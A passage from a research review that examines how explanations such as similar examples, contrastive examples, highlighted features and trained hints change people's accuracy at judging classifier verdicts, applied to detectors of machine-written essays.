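| Feature weights or highlighting | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar or typical examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

With a standard deviation of 12 points, the estimate for examples is a gain of 0.8 points, and the interval runs from a loss of 1.7 to a gain of 3.2. A test for differences between the three types found none (p = 0.49). They may still differ in how well they work, because the interval for examples includes both a useful gain and some harm.

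The figure of 0.07 is also weak evidence about whether examples help people judge text. Seven of the 27 articles tested examples, and their tasks involved the fat content of meals, wild bees, photographs of objects and animals, neurological disorders, mushrooms, insulin doses, and predictions about reoffending and forest cover. The articles on judging texts, such as toxic comments and fake reviews, mostly tested highlighted words. Haag's 27 articles do not include Lai and Tan's 2019 study, and Haag's rules exclude designs like that of Chen and colleagues, in which the same people used several displays.

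On this scale, the 7.8-point gain from examples in the hotel study would be between 0.5 and 0.7, depending on how much the participants differed from one another. This is consistent with the pooled figure, because its interval describes the average effect and single studies can fall outside it. The hotel study also left unusual room for improvement. Its classifier was right 87% of the time, but its readers were close to guessing, and those who saw only the verdict reached 61.9%. Almost anything that made them trust the classifier more would have raised their scores. A teacher who can already recognize some machine-written essays, or who accepts most of a detector's verdicts, has less to gain.

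### Larger effects in weaker studies

Haag rated each study's risk of bias, meaning the chance that flaws in its design or reporting distorted the result. The ratings cover how researchers assigned people to groups, whether they departed from the planned procedure, whether data were missing, how they measured the outcome, and whether they reported results selectively. The most common problem was too little information about how researchers had assigned people. Of the 33 studies, 17 had a low risk, 12 raised some concerns and 4 had a high risk.

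Adding an explanation to advice had an average effect of 0.05 in the low-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in the high-risk studies. When Haag left out the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell from 0.09 to 0.07, and its interval (−0.01 to 0.15) included zero. The true benefit of adding an explanation may therefore be even smaller than 0.09.

The ratings don't prove that the flaws caused the larger effects, since the four high-risk studies may also have used tasks in which explanations help more. But they are a reason to be careful with small studies of new displays. Koike and colleagues' study with four annotators and Chen and colleagues' study with 26 volunteers both favoured examples, but neither result is precise enough to outweigh the pooled evidence.

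### Learning whether the verdict was right

Explanations might work better if people found out afterwards whether a verdict was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* by reanalysing 74 studies from a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. In the typical study, participants worked through about 30 cases in one session, with no practice, and were never told the right answers. Only ten of the 74 studies included conditions with such feedback.

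Berger and colleagues also use Hedges' g, but with a stricter comparison than Haag's. They compare people who have AI help with either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever does better. Examples can therefore show a benefit in Haag's comparison but not in this one. In the hotel study, examples raised accuracy to 69.7%, above that of people who saw only the verdict but still 17 points below the classifier's.

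These are the average effects, with 95% credible intervals:

| Studies | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| With AI explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

People who had explanations but no feedback did clearly worse than the better of the two alone. Those who had both explanations and feedback tended to do better, although the interval includes zero. Berger and colleagues estimate the difference between these two situations at 0.60 (0 to 0.94), with a 97% probability that it is positive. They found no evidence that feedback made a difference in studies without explanations.

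Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when people can use feedback to learn how reliable the AI is. This is plausible, but the evidence is too weak to establish it. No study in the collection gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the comparison is between studies with different tasks. The figure for explanations with feedback comes from only 24 of the 370 results. The direction of the pattern stayed the same when they accounted for other known differences between the studies, but they describe their analysis as "by no means definitive". They also combine explanations of every type, so the figures don't show whether feedback would make similar examples more useful.

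The benefit of feedback may be larger than these estimates if people improve as they see more cases. Only three of the ten studies with feedback tracked how people's use of the AI changed from case to case. The other seven reported one average that included the early cases, before anyone could have learned much.

Teachers ordinarily get very little feedback of this kind. A teacher who accepts a machine-written essay as the student's own will probably never learn of the mistake. If she accuses a student who denies it, a hearing may settle the case without establishing who wrote the essay.

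A university could provide the feedback in training instead. Teachers would use the detector's verdict and matches to judge essays written under supervision and new chatbot answers to the same questions, and would learn the true origin of each text after judging it. Berger and colleagues caution that feedback helps only when the available cues predict the right answer. If a detector's matches mostly reflect topic, teachers could at most learn to ignore the matches.

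## How the choice of examples affects the acceptance of wrong answers

A program that explains a classifier's verdicts by showing similar examples can search all the labelled items or only those in the predicted class. If it searches only the predicted class, every verdict, right or wrong, comes with supporting examples.

Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, illustrate this selection problem with a photograph of a bird that a classifier wrongly labels as a Caspian Tern. The program then shows the most similar photographs of Caspian Terns. Terns look alike, so the examples resemble the bird and the label seems right. Someone who also saw the most similar photographs of other terns might notice that another species fits better.

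The same thing could happen with an essay. Suppose a detector wrongly flags a student's paragraph on the plague and shows the five closest machine-written passages, with similarities between 0.90 and 0.92. The teacher finds the same formal tone in all five and accepts the flag. She can't know that the datastore also holds five human-written passages with similarities between 0.90 and 0.93.

This kind of display shows five supporting examples whether the verdict is right or wrong, so the number of examples is no evidence for the verdict (the likelihood ratio is 1). Only the closeness of the examples can help. If the examples look close for 20% of wrong verdicts, a reader who accepts a verdict whenever they look close will accept 20% of the mistakes. If the classes are so alike that the examples look close for 80% of wrong verdicts, she will accept 80%.

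In three experiments testing how much this matters, people saw a photograph with a classifier's label and said whether the label was right. Giang Nguyen and Anh Nguyen worked on all three, so the designs are easy to compare, but the results don't come from independent teams.

### Everyday objects and dog breeds

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) analysed answers from 320 people recruited online. About half judged labels for photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories of animals and objects. The others judged dog breeds. Each person answered 30 test questions with one type of display.

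Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence in it. One group saw only these, and another also saw the three nearest neighbours from the predicted class. The remaining groups saw a heatmap over the photograph. Two of the heatmap methods, GradCAM and Extremal Perturbation, mark the areas that contributed most to the label. The third marks the most noticeable object without using the classifier.

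These are the results for ordinary photographs, half of them with a wrong label:

| Added to label and confidence | ImageNet: right labels accepted | ImageNet: wrong labels rejected | Dogs: right labels accepted | Dogs: wrong labels rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6% | 60.8% | 75.1% | 41.7% |
| GradCAM | 89.1% | 59.4% | 77.9% | 39.5% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 86.7% | 60.3% | 79.0% | 32.5% |
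| Noticeable object | 83.8% | 60.4% | 71.2% | 46.2% |
| Three neighbours | 89.3% | 63.3% | 79.6% | 33.0% |

On ImageNet, people who saw neighbours did slightly better on both right and wrong labels, though the gain of 2.5 percentage points on wrong labels could easily be due to chance. On dogs, people who saw neighbours rejected wrong labels 8.7 percentage points less often than people who saw only the confidence. If all answers were independent, the 95% interval for that difference would run from about 1 to 16 points.

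The researchers also included photographs altered slightly to make the classifier fail. Over the whole test, neighbours raised accuracy from 72.4% to 76.1% on ImageNet and lowered it from 61.7% to 57.2% on dogs, a statistically significant drop. On ImageNet, neighbours did significantly better than GradCAM and the noticeable-object heatmap.

The results of the two tasks probably differed because of what people could see for themselves. In one ImageNet case, the classifier labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet. The nearest lorikeet examples had a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked, so people could see the mistake. In the dog task, the nearest examples often showed a breed almost identical to the right one, and most participants weren't dog experts.

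On ImageNet, neighbours also helped people reject the classifier's wrong labels only when its confidence was low. When confidence was below 30%, people shown neighbours rejected 88.6% of the wrong labels, compared with 78.6% for people shown only the confidence. When it was between 40% and 60%, people shown neighbours rejected fewer, 55.0% compared with 59.2%. When it was at least 80%, the two groups rejected about the same share.

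Before each question, participants in every group saw a definition of the predicted class and three random photographs from it. The experiment therefore measures what the nearest examples add to random ones, and one-sided examples may have a larger effect on people who would otherwise see none.

Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how accurate people would be if right and wrong labels were as common as in the original collections. On dogs, people shown neighbours would be the most accurate, at 82.9%, compared with 81.1% for a program that accepted every label with at least 50% confidence and rejected the rest. This is mainly because neighbours raised acceptance of right, high-confidence labels from 86.7% to 97.5%, and 71% of the dog photographs have such labels. As with the hotel reviews, the examples could raise average accuracy while making people worse at catching mistakes.

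### Marking the parts that match

A nearest-neighbour classifier can have the selection problem too, even though its neighbours determine its prediction. In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) used one that predicts the most common class among the 20 closest images. The display showed up to five of those neighbours, all from the winning class. A label could win with eight of the 20 votes, and the screen would show five examples for it and none against. Only the confidence score, 40% in this case, would indicate that there were other votes.

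The researchers compared this display with a new one that marks matching parts. The new display's classifier cuts each image into 49 patches, re-ranks the 50 nearest images by their five best-matching pairs of patches, and chooses a class by a vote among the top 20. The new display also shows up to five neighbours from the winning class, but it uses boxes to link the matching patches, such as the heads of two birds.

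The bird experiment had 355 participants, about 60 for each display. Each person judged 30 labels drawn from equal numbers of right and wrong ones. The figure for right labels with plain neighbours follows from the paper's other results:

| Added to label and confidence | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.9% | 41.2% | 65.5% |
| Up to five neighbours | 96.3% | 33.2% | 64.8% |
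| Up to five neighbours with matching parts marked | 86.0% | 53.5% | 69.7% |

People shown plain neighbours as examples accepted two thirds of the wrong labels. *PCNN* reports this figure as 81.5%, but that is the share they accepted of all labels, right and wrong.

The boxes themselves seem to have improved accuracy. When the researchers hid them but chose neighbours the same way, overall accuracy was 65.7% instead of 69.7%. With a second version, which matches patches by another method, accuracy was 67.6% with boxes and 64.1% without. Both differences were statistically significant. The comparison with plain neighbours is harder to interpret because each classifier's group saw different photographs and different mistakes.

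On ImageNet, hiding the boxes made no significant difference. People with no explanation did best, at 81.6%, compared with 75.8% for people with plain neighbours, but these two groups also judged different photographs and labels.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that plain neighbours tend to mislead people into trusting wrong labels. The bird results for wrong labels support this, but people with plain neighbours also rejected fewer than 4% of the right labels. The classifier labels 85.5% of the test birds correctly, so someone who accepted every label would be right 85.5% of the time. If people responded to right and wrong labels as they did in the experiment, those with plain neighbours would judge 87.1% of labels correctly in ordinary use. Those with matching parts marked would catch more of the wrong labels but judge only 80.5% correctly overall, because they would also reject many more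 right ones.

### A highlighted lemon

Marking similar areas in a photograph and an example can also make a wrong label more persuasive. Kenny, Delaney and Keane's *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (2023) tested 163 people on 24 misclassified ImageNet photographs and eight correctly classified ones, which served as attention checks. Each photograph came with a neighbour from the training data. For half of the misclassified photographs, boxes marked the area that most influenced the classification and a similar area in the neighbour. Participants rated how correct the label was, from 1 to 5.

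The classifier had labelled one photograph of a pot pie decorated with lemons as "lemon". The box highlighted a piece of lemon and similar flesh in the neighbour. On four ambiguous photographs of this kind, the average rating was 3.04 with boxes and 2.83 without.

That is a small effect, and the evidence for it is weak. Kenny and colleagues separated the ambiguous photographs only after seeing the ratings, and they tested for a change in only one direction (p = 0.036). They found the effect in just one of two sets of photographs. They measured opinions of the label, so the experiment doesn't show whether boxes would make more people accept the label. Every participant saw a neighbour with every photograph, so the experiment can't show what effect the neighbours had.

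The researchers consider the higher ratings appropriate because there was lemon in the picture. They also acknowledge an ethical concern about making incorrect labels seem less incorrect. Both points are reasonable, since a box can help people understand why a classifier made a mistake, and that understanding can make the mistake easier to excuse.

This need not conflict with the bird experiment, in which people saw boxes on up to five neighbours. The researchers suspect that some of those boxes raised doubts because they marked uninformative background. Kenny and colleagues' program searched 50 neighbours for the one area most like the marked part of the photograph. Such a search can usually find something that matches, which makes the selection problem worse.

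### Examples from several classes

Contrastive examples come from rival classes as well as the predicted one. Probable-class nearest neighbours (PCNN) takes the nearest image from each of the classes that the classifier ranks as most likely. For the tern, the display would include the nearest image of a Caspian Tern and the nearest image from each of four other species.

The researchers tested this with 60 people from their own institution. Thirty-three saw five neighbours from the predicted species, and 27 saw one neighbour from each of the five most probable species. Each person judged 30 labels, again from equal pools of right and wrong ones:

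| Examples | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five from the predicted species | 91.0% | 22.3% | 54.6% |
| One from each of five species | 79.8% | 49.3% | 64.6% |

The 27-point gain on wrong labels is large, and its 95% interval would run from about 19 to 35 points even with a correlation of 0.05 between one person's answers. The overall gain of 10 points is slightly inflated, because the first group seems to have seen more wrong labels than right ones. With an equal mix, it would be about 8 points.

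People with contrastive examples also rejected more than twice as many right labels, so they may have caught more mistakes partly because they had become more suspicious. A calculation suggests that the examples from other species also helped them choose which labels to reject. If the first group had rejected extra labels at random until it rejected as many right ones as the second group did, it would have caught about 32% of the mistakes, compared with the second group's 49%.

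The experiment had far more mistakes than ordinary use would. The classifier labels 88.6% of the test birds correctly. If people behaved as they did in the experiment, 1,000 labels would divide like this:

| | Five from the predicted species | One from each of five species |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels rejected, out of 114 | 25 | 56 |
| Right labels rejected, out of 886 | 80 | 179 |
| Share of rejections that are justified | 24% | 24% |
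| Labels judged correctly | 83% | 76% |

With contrastive examples, people would find more than twice as many mistakes but judge fewer labels correctly overall. Contrastive examples would raise accuracy only if more than about 29% of labels were wrong. Nguyen and colleagues don't report this calculation, but they warn that showing several candidates could reduce people's confidence too much in urgent, high-stakes decisions.

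Whether contrastive examples are worth using depends on what happens after a rejection. If a rejection only leads to a second check, contrastive examples double the mistakes found for about double the work. If a rejection is final, the one-sided display does better on average.

### Neighbours that change what people see

Neighbours can still be harmful when they aren't restricted to the predicted class. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, asked 149 online workers to predict whether a classifier would label a photograph as being about baseball. Participants first gave their own answer, then predicted the classifier's label, and then learned what it was.

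Participants worked through three blocks of 20 photographs. From the second block on, one group also saw each photograph's four nearest neighbours, whatever their class. The researchers had deliberately chosen many photographs whose neighbours came from the other class.

In the last block, people with neighbours predicted 14.3 of the classifier's 20 labels correctly, compared with 12.8 for people without them. The classifier labelled 14 photographs correctly in every block, so someone who always predicted the true label would have scored 14. The neighbours therefore helped, but people who had them scored barely higher than they would have with that strategy, which needs no examples. The neighbours helped most when they belonged to the class the classifier chose. When few of them did, people tended to predict worse than the group without neighbours. The paper doesn't report predictions separately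 for right and wrong labels.

The neighbours also seem to have affected what people thought the photographs showed. The group shown neighbours identified 98.9% of photographs correctly before seeing any neighbours, then 92.4% and 93.4% in the next two blocks. The group not shown neighbours stayed at about 98%. On one photograph, only 56% of people shown neighbours were right, compared with 99% of those who weren't.

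Glasgow and colleagues suggest that people had begun to see the images as the classifier did. Some may instead have confused the two questions, or taken "about baseball in some way" more loosely after seeing related pictures. Either way, people identify baseball almost perfectly without help. Judging whether a model wrote an essay is much harder for most readers, so the neighbours could influence them more.

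### Trusting the less helpful explanation

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) found that asking people which display they trust can lead designers to choose the wrong examples.

Participants looked at photographs of meals and decided whether the share of fat was above a given percentage. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, recommended an answer. One kind of explanation showed four photographs of similar meals that the AI had put on the same side of that percentage, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognized. Sixty-five people received both kinds, each for half of the 24 meals.

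| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |

The 15-point difference on wrong recommendations was statistically significant (p = 0.01), but the 3-point difference on right ones was not. Even so, 65% of participants placed more trust in the AI with the ingredient lists, 68% found it more helpful and 63% preferred it.

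In a separate experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer instead of giving their own. The preference reversed, with 62% preferring the similar meals and 58% trusting them more, although people predicted equally well with both.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect the difference comes from effort. People who have to predict the AI's output can't avoid studying its explanations, so they prefer the kind that takes less thought, while people making their own decision can skip a demanding explanation and follow the recommendation. The experiments don't test this account directly, but if it is right, it is a serious problem for a detector's display, because a busy teacher can also ignore the explanation.

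Examples from the predicted class can also expose a mistake when the AI is identifying meals. In one case, the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and a careful viewer could see that the four example photographs showed the wrong food. This resembles the lorikeet case more than the terns. When the researchers asked 11 other people to think aloud, many said that the photographs made errors easier to spot, yet these people agreed with wrong recommendations more often when they saw photographs. Some hadn't noticed that the meal differed from the examples.

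Whether viewers can recognize a bad match explains most of the apparent conflict between the experiments. Most people can tell churros from fries, but few can tell similar dog breeds apart. When viewers can't tell the classes apart, close examples from the wrong class look like support for the wrong answer. Examples from other classes then help by giving viewers something to compare them with, but they also make correct labels look more doubtful.

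### Comparing passages instead of pictures

None of these experiments used prose, so we can only infer that their results apply to a text detector. ExaGPT should be less prone to the selection problem, because it displays the ten nearest spans whatever their labels. A teacher may therefore find human-written matches beneath a span coloured as machine-like, as with the novel published in 1993, where two of the ten matches were human-written.

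But ExaGPT's display is contrastive only when a span's matches include both human-written and machine-written text. When it wrongly flags an essay, most of the matches behind the chosen spans will usually be machine-written, and these misleading matches make the evidence look one-sided. If all ten matches for a span are machine-written, the teacher sees no human-written passage for it, even if the eleventh is human-written and almost as close. The ten matches for the 1993 novel were almost equally similar to it, so such omissions could be common.

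For every span, a designer could add the closest human-written and the closest machine-written passage while keeping the original count of labels. Without the count, showing equal numbers from each class would hide how the vote went. With both, a teacher could see that eight of the ten nearest passages came from a model and that the best human-written match was nearly as close as the best machine-written one.

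If teachers responded to flagged essays as people responded to bird labels, switching to contrastive examples would protect more honest students but also lead teachers to dismiss more correct flags. In the earlier example, a detector flags 86 machine-written essays and 9 human-written ones. With examples from the predicted class only, teachers would clear two of the nine honest students and dismiss about 8 of the 86 correct flags. With contrastive examples, they would clear between four and five and dismiss about 17. A university would gain from the switch if it considered a false accusation more than about four times as bad as a missed case. That ratio is unreliable, because nothing suggests that teachers would reject verdicts at the same rates as people looking at birds.

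Text is also slower to compare than photographs. A person can take in five photographs at a glance, but ten matches of up to 20 tokens each can mean reading 200 tokens for a single span. A teacher may read only the first two or three matches and look at the labels. If the display lists the closest matches first, those few could easily all have the same label.

A bad match is also harder to recognize in text because the most visible difference between two passages is usually their topic, which is only weak evidence of authorship. In the lorikeet photographs, the visible difference in colour was a real reason to doubt the label. Contrastive examples can show a teacher that human-written passages are just as close to the text she is judging, but she still has to know which similarities matter.

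## Other kinds of evidence shown to people judging authorship

Koike and colleagues built ExaGPT on the premise that people judge a text's origin by checking whether it shares more passages with human or with machine writing. Two ways to test this premise are to ask good readers what they look for and to measure how well readers judge when shown other kinds of evidence. Researchers have done both, but mostly in separate experiments with different texts and tasks, so their accuracy figures can't be ranked against each other.

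### Readers who get no help

In early studies, people spotted machine-written news articles, product reviews and comments only at chance level, according to *Automatic Detection of Machine Generated Text* (Jawahar, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan, 2020). A later survey, *Machine Generated Text* (2022), cites a study in which readers were right more than 70% of the time on the longest excerpts.

Machine-written texts that fool people can be the easiest for a program to detect. Jawahar and colleagues explain that a model restricted to its most likely next words uses common words too often. A program can detect this by counting those words, but a reader notices only that the prose is fluent.

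People who often use language models for writing are far better at recognizing machine-written text than people who don't. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, paid freelancers to judge articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from American newspapers and magazines. Language models wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles, so readers couldn't tell the two apart by topic. On the first 60 articles, four readers who didn't use language models for writing flagged 57% of the machine-written articles and about 52% of the human-written ones. Five frequent users flagged 93% and 3%, respectively. The non-users were nearly as confident as the frequent users, at 4.0 against 4.4 on a five-point scale.

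Nobody had trained the frequent users or told them which answers were right. But the researchers found one excellent reader, then recruited four people with similar backgrounds. All four did well, which suggests the background matters, though five people can't show how many frequent users are this good.

The five then judged another 240 articles, some of them paraphrased or written by newer models. Over all 300 they did as follows:

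| Reader | Machine-written articles flagged | Human-written articles flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.7% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 88.0% | 12.0% |
| 3 | 59.3% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 97.3% | 6.0% |
| 5 | 93.3% | 1.3% |
| Majority vote | 99.3% | 0% |

The majority vote was wrong about one article. But a student's essay usually has one reader, and on average these readers flagged 87% of the machine-written articles and 5.6% of the human-written ones. If 100 of 1,000 essays were machine-written, a reader with those rates would flag 87 of them and about 50 of the 900 human-written ones, so only 63% of the flagged essays would be machine-written. A panel of five would be much safer, though no false alarms in 150 human-written articles is still compatible with a true rate of about 2%. The articles were also professionally edited, and student essays may differ from machine writing in other ways.

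### The cues that good readers name

The five readers explained every answer in a paragraph. Russell and colleagues had GPT-4o sort these explanations by the cues they mentioned, and many mentioned several:

| Cue | Share of explanations | Typical sign of machine writing |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53.1% | Overused words such as "testament" and "crucial" |
| Sentence structure | 35.9% | "Not only … but also", or lists that always have three items |
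| Grammar and punctuation | 24.8% | No small errors |
| Originality | 23.7% | Safe writing without surprises or humour |
| Quotations | 22.3% | Speakers who all sound like the article |
| Clarity | 19.5% | Too much explaining, or irrelevant detail |

This supports ExaGPT's premise only in part. Machine-written texts share overused phrases, so a teacher who had never noticed one of these phrases could recognise a text as machine-written after seeing ten retrieved passages that contain it. The passages might also reveal overused names. The name Emily or Sarah appeared in 63.3% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of those by Claude, a rival model, but only one of the five readers noticed such names.

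Other cues are visible only across the whole article. A teacher can't tell from spans of at most 20 tokens that all the speakers sound alike or that nothing in the piece is funny. The readers also had no passages to compare and relied on patterns they remembered, so the study can't show whether a side-by-side comparison would have helped them. The reasons people give also aren't always what led them to their answer.

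The less experienced readers used bad cues. They took any unusual word or neutral tone as a sign of a machine, and expected people to use more correct grammar than models do. Good readers made similar mistakes. When they wrongly flagged an article as machine-written, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically because the human author had used a word such as "delve".

For the last batch, the researchers compiled the five readers' cues into a guidebook and told o1-pro, a model from late 2024, to write articles that people using the guidebook wouldn't recognize as AI-written. Reader 3, who took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, missed all 30, but the majority vote still caught every one. GPT-4o, used as a detector with the same guidebook, caught at most one. The readers probably notice more than they can list, which is a reason to doubt that a list of cues would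 turn a novice into an expert.

### Colouring the predictable words

A program can also show readers a property of the text that they can't see for themselves. In *GLTR*, Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019) introduced a way of colouring words by how predictable they are, with green for the most predictable. In their tests, human-written texts used words outside a language model's 100 most likely choices about 2.4 times as often as generated texts did. Koike and colleagues later used the same colouring for one of the methods they compared with ExaGPT.

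Thirty-five students in a university course on language processing each judged five texts without the colours and then five with them. Each set of five had two texts from the New York Times, two from the 2019 model GPT-2, and one from a program that the Washington Post used for sports and election reports. Accuracy rose from 54.2% without the colours to 72.3% with them.

Because three of every five texts were generated, a student who called everything fake would have scored 60%. The students scored lower than that without the colours, because they trusted too many texts, and about 12 points higher than that with them. Some of the gain may come from practice, since the coloured round was always second. The researchers also gave a short tutorial between the rounds, with an example of each kind of text, so the paper's phrase "without any prior training" is a slight overstatement.

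GLTR doesn't classify text as human or machine-written, so the students had to interpret the colours themselves. This worked on GPT-2's output, but the colours can mislead readers of newer text if a model uses more surprising words or a student writes very predictably.

### Hints trained on people's decisions

Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to write hints that lead people to the right answer. Most developers instead write explanations that seem sensible and test them on people afterwards, if at all.

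Their human-written texts were Reddit posts of 50 to 250 words from before ChatGPT's release. GPT-5.4 summarized each post and then wrote a new one from the summary, with instructions to sound like a real person on a forum. Readers saw each text with two to six hints, all beginning "Look for". They were not shown a verdict, since it could have biased them.

In the first stage, three ordinary models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1) wrote the hints. On a public website, 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 decisions about 2,712 texts and were right 51.3% of the time. They answered "AI" for 41.2% of the machine-written texts and 38.8% of the human-written ones, so that answer had a likelihood ratio of only 1.06. No group read the texts without hints, so the hints may have been useless or even harmful, and the texts may also have been very hard to judge.

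The wording of the hints was at least part of the problem. One machine-written post describes being "pumped but pretty nervous" about a new job. Describing this phrase as a neatly balanced contrast suggests that a machine wrote it, while describing it as informal emotional language suggests that a person did. On machine-written texts, people were right 65.3% of the time when the hints leaned towards a machine and 37.3% when they leaned towards a person. The ordinary models' hints often leaned towards a person, regardless of whether a person or a machine had written the text.

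To train a better hint-writer, Shu and colleagues first used the volunteers' decisions to build a simulator, a program that estimates how likely a person is to answer "AI" when given a text and its hints. Since the researchers know the text's origin, they can use this to calculate q, the estimated probability of a correct answer.

The simulator correctly predicted 71.0% of individual answers on new texts, compared with 60.8% for a version that saw only the text, so the hints clearly helped predict how people would answer. Shu and colleagues put the ceiling on accuracy at 72.9%, which is how often an answer matched the majority for the same text and hints. But with only about four answers in each case, the majority would match about 69% of answers even if everyone had flipped a coin. The real ceiling is therefore probably well below 72.9%, which makes the simulator's 71.0% surprisingly high.

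They then trained Qwen 3.6, an openly available language model, by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's outputs and makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. For each text, Qwen wrote eight sets of hints, and each set earned the reward

$$r = \max(1 + \ln q,\; -5)$$

A set with q = 0.8 scores 0.78, one with q = 0.4 scores 0.08, and one with q = 0.05 scores −2.00. The logarithm penalises hints that would mislead almost everyone especially heavily. Training then favoured the sets that scored above the average of the eight, with small penalties for long hints and for moving too far from the original model.

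For the final test, Shu and colleagues randomly assigned 693 new participants to hints from one of four trained models. These people made 7,455 decisions about 678 new texts, half of them machine-written. The accuracies are statistical estimates that allow for differences between participants and between texts:

| What the hint-writer was trained on | All texts | Human-written | Machine-written |
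|---|---|---|---|
| People's decisions | 63.7% | 66.6% | 60.7% |
| Decisions by a language model posing as a participant | 55.1% | 61.8% | 48.2% |
| Whether its own verdict was right | 54.6% | 61.0% | 48.1% |
| A language model's preferences between hints | 51.0% | 57.6% | 44.3% |

The 8.6-point advantage over the second-best hints is good evidence for training on people's decisions, because hints were assigned at random. The rise from 51.3% to 63.7% is less informative, because those figures come from different people and texts. Every group in the final test saw hints, so the benefit over reading the text alone is unknown.

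Even with the best hints, people mistook a third of the human-written texts for machine-written ones. An answer of "AI" had a likelihood ratio of 1.8, which would raise a 10% chance of machine authorship to only 17%, too low for a teacher to accuse anyone.

### A veiled verdict, and a different test

It is also unclear how the best hints worked. Qwen writes hints for a new text without being given its origin. To earn a high reward in training, it had to infer the origin and choose wording that pointed to it. One human-written post by an unemployed graduate came with a hint to look for "grammatical awkwardness", which most people would take as a sign of a human author. Readers may have learned something about the text from such hints, or they may have followed the verdict the hints implied.

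If people mainly followed the verdict that the hints implied, telling them the verdict openly might have helped them more. The model trained on its own verdicts judged 85.7% of texts correctly, but people who saw its hints judged only 54.6% correctly. Anyone who was told its verdict and always accepted it would have scored 85.7%, but would also have accepted every mistake, which Shu and colleagues wanted to avoid.

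The 63.7% measures something different from the 61.5% that annotators achieved with ExaGPT's examples. Shu and colleagues' participants judged an ordinary mix of texts without seeing a verdict, while ExaGPT's annotators saw verdicts that the researchers had chosen so that half were wrong.

A reader who always agrees with a detector that is right 90% of the time would score 90% in the first kind of test but only 50% in the second. If hints work by implying a verdict, they could also raise accuracy in Shu and colleagues' test without helping people notice mistakes. ExaGPT's annotators also read different texts, which came from 2022 and 2023 models rather than from GPT-5.4 writing posts to pass as human.

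### TELL's written reasons

TELL, Creo and Ranganath's detector, gives a written reason for each passage it marks. These reasons can point to evidence that no similar passage would show. In one example, a machine-written text about a file-sharing system describes two servers, with one acting as both the server and the other as the client. TELL flags the contradiction, which a reader can check without comparing the text with anything else.

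Creo and Ranganath had TELL comment on 200 articles that Russell and colleagues' five expert readers had already commented on. Five language models then compared the two sets of comments without knowing which was which. They preferred TELL's comments between 66.3% and 78.3% of the time, for an average win rate of 72.3%. This figure doesn't measure readers' accuracy, because no person took part in the comparison. Creo and Ranganath say they couldn't afford a human evaluation.

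Such a win rate may be weak evidence that the comments help people. In Shu and colleagues' test, the hints trained on a language model's preferences gave the lowest accuracy. TELL's training also rewarded reasons that another language model rated as credible. Its comments averaged 444 characters, compared with 357 for the experts', and the judges may have liked the extra detail more than a busy teacher would.

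Creo and Ranganath warn that explanations can anchor people to a wrong verdict, and they encouraged TELL to mark signs of both human and machine writing in the same text, which is similar to showing contrastive examples. They also regard TELL's explanations as part of the detector because it writes its comments and verdict together, but the comments may not have produced the verdict. A tester could change the comments and see whether the verdict changes, much as one can swap the labels of nearest neighbours.

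### Describing the style of similar authors

Similar examples can be long and hard to compare when someone has to judge which of several people wrote a text. Alshomary and colleagues replaced them with a description in words. They used a version of LUAR, the authorship embedding, averaged the embeddings of each author's texts, and grouped authors with similar averages. A language model described the style of every text, and merging these descriptions gave 1,470 features, such as "passive voice".

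Each group's features were then weighted by how common they were in the group compared with the whole collection. To describe a new text, the program finds the groups closest to it, and ChatGPT turns their main features into a short paragraph.

The descriptions fit the texts only loosely. Three people rated, on a scale from 1 to 3, how well features applied to 40 new texts. Features from the closest group averaged 2.41, and those from the least similar group averaged 2.10.

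In the main study, four annotators saw one text and three candidates, and picked the candidate by the same author. They did some of the tasks with descriptions and others without. These are their results on tasks where the embedding itself picked the right author:

| Annotator | Without descriptions | With descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 83% |
| 2 | 43% | 83% |
| 3 | 71% | 71% |
| 4 | 43% | 71% |

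Average accuracy rose from 57% without descriptions to 77% with them, and guessing would have scored 33%. The percentages fit only six or seven tasks per person in each condition, which would mean 16 right answers out of 28 without descriptions and 20 out of 26 with them. If the answers were independent, a difference of this size would arise by chance about one time in eight. The two conditions also used different tasks, and those with descriptions may have been easier.

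On the remaining fifth of the tasks, the embedding picked the wrong author, and so did the annotators, with or without descriptions. If those tasks are counted as failures, accuracy would be about 46% without descriptions and 62% with them. The whole gain came from tasks where the embedding was right. That would make sense if people matched the descriptions to each other instead of studying the texts, because texts that are close in the embedding tend to get similar descriptions.

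### Why agreement is not accuracy

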